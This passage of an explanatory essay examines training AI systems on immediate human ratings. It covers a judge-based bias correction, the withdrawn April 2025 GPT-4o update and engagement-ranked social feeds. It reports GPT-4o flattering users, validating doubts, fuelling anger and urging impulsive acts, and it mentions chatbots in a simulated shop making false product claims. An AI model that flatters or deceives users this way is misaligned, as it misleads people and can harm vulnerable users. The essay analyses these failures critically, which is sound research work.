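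For some types of bias, the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to find those types and reverse the judge's verdicts on them. After this step, it identified the biased answer 82.2% of the time. Someone working with real ratings would have to know which types of bias to expect and collect examples of each.

To see how much the method depends on the judge, Horter and colleagues added random errors to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time. On average, the weights still helped more when the judge was right than they hurt when it was wrong. But the researchers only recalculated the weights and did not train new models, and a small average advantage may not be enough to reverse the learned order.

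The smaller test provides much less evidence, because only 21 of its 205 questions were used for testing. The corrected model chose the sound answer 49.2% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the untrained model, a difference that could be due to chance. It did clearly better than models trained with a fixed β, which scored 9–10%. The judge for this set, a version of ChatGPT, was right 98% of the time, so its errors can't explain why the corrected model still gave biased answers to about half the questions. One possible reason is that the model had only about 160 questions to learn from.

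### Mistakes that do not show in the text

The smaller test covers eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. None of them concerns how far ahead people look or judging an experience by its peak. The larger test covers 29, including the planning fallacy, which is the graduate student's mistake about the deadline. Its questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests for the planning fallacy by asking a language model what share of a project's time to allocate to a task, with or without the information that similar projects ran late. The model shows the fallacy if this information barely changes its estimate.

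This bias is an error in predicting how long something will take, not a failure to give later outcomes enough weight. The 67.6% is also an average over all 29 types, so it doesn't show how well the method would correct short-sighted ratings.

A more basic reason to doubt that it would correct the ratings in the television shop is that a judge who read only the conversations would have no better evidence than the customer. In a test of the gambler's fallacy, the question contains everything a judge needs to recognise the mistake. In the shop, a customer who prefers the chatbot that promises 8K resolution is reasoning well from what they have been told, and only someone who can see the product table or the outcome could detect the error. Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer, gave nearly perfect ratings to chatbots that made false claims.

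Lowering β for every rating of this kind would limit the damage, but it would also discard information from the honest ratings. Choosing which ratings get a lower β also raises the question of paternalism, since the judge is deciding which of people's stated preferences to discount. Showing customers the outcome before they rate avoids part of that problem, because they still make the judgement themselves, now knowing whether the television has 8K resolution.

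## Deployed systems trained on immediate reactions

ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button have usually just read the reply and haven't yet acted on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on these ratings. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations.

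The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version had praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

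OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. The model did well on prepared test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

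For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were also more likely to come back to it daily, so neither the immediate ratings nor a measure covering several days exposed the flattery as a problem. In the television shop, waiting helped because customers learned whether the product had the feature they needed. A return visit gives no such information, and it is itself a choice that the same bias can affect.

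The users who complained after the release were ChatGPT's most vocal and may not have taken part in the A/B test, so their complaints don't show that people changed their minds.

### What OpenAI could infer about the cause

OpenAI knew what it had changed and saw that the new version flattered people more than the previous one. This is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, but it doesn't show which part was. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account three days later was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had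 probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The model initially gives the two replies equally often, and the penalty for moving away from its starting point has strength λ = 0.1. With ideal optimisation, the results are as follows:

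| Changes included | Honest reply's lead in reward | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

In this example, the changes cause flattery mainly in combination. A developer who tested each change alone would see almost none, and removing any one of them would mostly fix the problem.

Retraining the model without the signal from user ratings would directly test whether that signal was the cause, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes such a test. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite than those accounts, saying that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is plausible, because approving replies also got higher ratings in the controlled experiments on flattery.

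But the ratings signal can't be the whole explanation. Soon after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. These included the March version, which predated the April signal and which OpenAI later restored. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI says it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the April update to be the first with an additional reward based on this feedback, and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

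Even if the ratings caused the flattery, this wouldn't show that the raters were short-sighted. As in the controlled experiments, they may have believed the praise, or wanted encouragement and got it. A click looks the same whatever the reason. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

### What changed afterwards

In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' judgement and to let volunteers try some models early. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

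Such tests can catch a flattering model before release, but they don't make the ratings themselves more informative. Measuring long-term satisfaction might, though it takes far more work than counting clicks. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already begun this work, surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This suggests that frequent use is a poor sign of benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, because people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more often.

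Averages can also hide harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. An A/B test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average rating or the share of users who return.

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. The earlier use of such signals had greatly increased daily use, and Altman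 reportedly thought that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on them.

OpenAI therefore went back to user ratings within eight months of the withdrawal. This does not necessarily break its promises, because other rewards and the new tests may keep flattery in check. But Schechner and colleagues describe a gain in daily use, which had also looked good for the version that OpenAI withdrew.

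Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now select a tone such as "friendly". Users choose this setting in advance rather than in reaction to a particular reply, so their choice is better evidence of what they want than a thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation. It isn't conclusive, because someone may choose a flattering tone for the same reason they would reward a flattering reply.

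When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, a small group of users begged Sam Altman to keep it. They had used it for months, so their attachment was more than an immediate reaction. It could be a settled preference or a dependence they would be better off without, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

### When a longer visit is worth less

An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Social media feeds rely on the same inference when they choose posts and videos by predicting what people will click on or watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a feed to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. Refilling a bowl of salad would be kind, but the guest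 may hope the host will take the chips away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who looks at one item after another. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain in the same time by doing something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
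- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.

If an item doesn't hook the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The average length of a visit, in items, is

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term counts the items that the user wanted, and the second counts those they looked at only because they couldn't stop. A wanted item brings a net gain of v − W and an unwanted one costs W, so the benefit of a visit is

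benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p)

The user's reflective self knows the average value of a visit and doesn't open the app if that value is negative, much as Beth takes a detour to avoid the donut shop.

Suppose v = 3 and W = 1.

| p (hooks the impulsive self) | q (keeps the reflective self interested) | Length of visit | Benefit of visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
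| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 7 |

In the first four rows, the platform makes its content harder to put down, and visits triple in length while the user's benefit falls from 4 to 0. If the content becomes slightly harder still to put down, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the content that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

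The third and last rows have the same average length but very different benefits. Collecting more data on visit lengths wouldn't distinguish them, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged. This is a milder version of the problem Mindermann and Armstrong describe, since the platform here knows the form of the human model and still can't tell a good visit from a bad one.

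Content that hooks people can also benefit them. Suppose more gripping items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + 2p, while q stays at 0.5. The benefit then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.88. A platform that maximised visit length would raise p to about 0.88, but one that avoided gripping content altogether would also leave its users worse off than they could be.

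Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to benefit its users, so all the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour. Real platforms also earn more from advertising when people stay longer. The model shows that misreading behaviour would be enough to produce visits that users regret, but not how much of the regret on real platforms comes from this.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys as a remedy. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after each visit and check whether longer visits were more satisfying. Satisfaction would keep rising with visit length for the content in the last row of the table, but would eventually fall for the content in the third. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the last row people want four of the five items, and in the third only two. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks,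 so the proposal is to use the answers to find out when clicks are a good guide, instead of relying on the answers alone.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they wanted what a feed showed them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately requested from Twitter the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares or time spent on a tweet.

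Each participant then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Comparing the two sets removes much of the effect of whom people choose to follow, though Twitter's ranking may have influenced those choices too. The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

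| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

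Engagement ranking did slightly better than recency at choosing tweets that people said they wanted, so engagement carries some information about preferences. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than recency. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, which would usually count as evidence that they preferred it.

The differences in what people wanted are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study also covers only one point in time. Over a longer period, authors may learn to write whatever the ranking promotes, which would affect the most recent tweets too.

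A newer audit suggests that the type of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked people how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but the correlation was −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted among those posts.

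People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to object. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 4% chance of a reply adds slightly more to a post's score than a certain like. If the ranking counts an objection as a sign of interest, it will show the person more posts that they are likely to object to.

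Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation fits their results but needs a causal test. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, so their estimates for replies rest on little data. People who reply angrily also aren't necessarily making a mistake. They may think the argument is worth having but not want more posts like the one that provoked it. In that case, the error lies entirely in treating the reply as a sign that they want more.

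### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each person, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

But a feed built on these answers could also reinforce what people already believe. Partisanship fell almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the selection was much less hostile and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of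 which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

It is hard to say whether a wish to hear mostly from one's own side is a bias. Milli and colleagues mention an earlier study of Facebook in which ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. In that study, asking people what they preferred seemed to correct a reflex. On Twitter, people still preferred their own political side when they had time to think. They may endorse that preference, or it may be a bias that a moment's reflection doesn't remove.

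Survey answers have other weaknesses. People may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, and may tire after judging 20 tweets in a row. Questions about individual tweets can't reveal whether the person would rather have put the phone down. People can also misremember an experience even when asked about it directly. The students in the cold-water experiment chose the longer trial in answer to a direct question.

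Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so neither audit can calculate a feed's normalised regret. The audits can show that two imperfect signals disagree. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self is right only by definition. A platform that treated survey answers as the truth would be making the same kind of assumption as one that trusts clicks.

Experiments that change what people see and then follow them for weeks come closer to measuring benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who gave up social media for a time seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. Happiness and polarisation are only part of what someone might want from a feed. A feed could do well on both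 and still waste an evening that the person had meant to spend differently.
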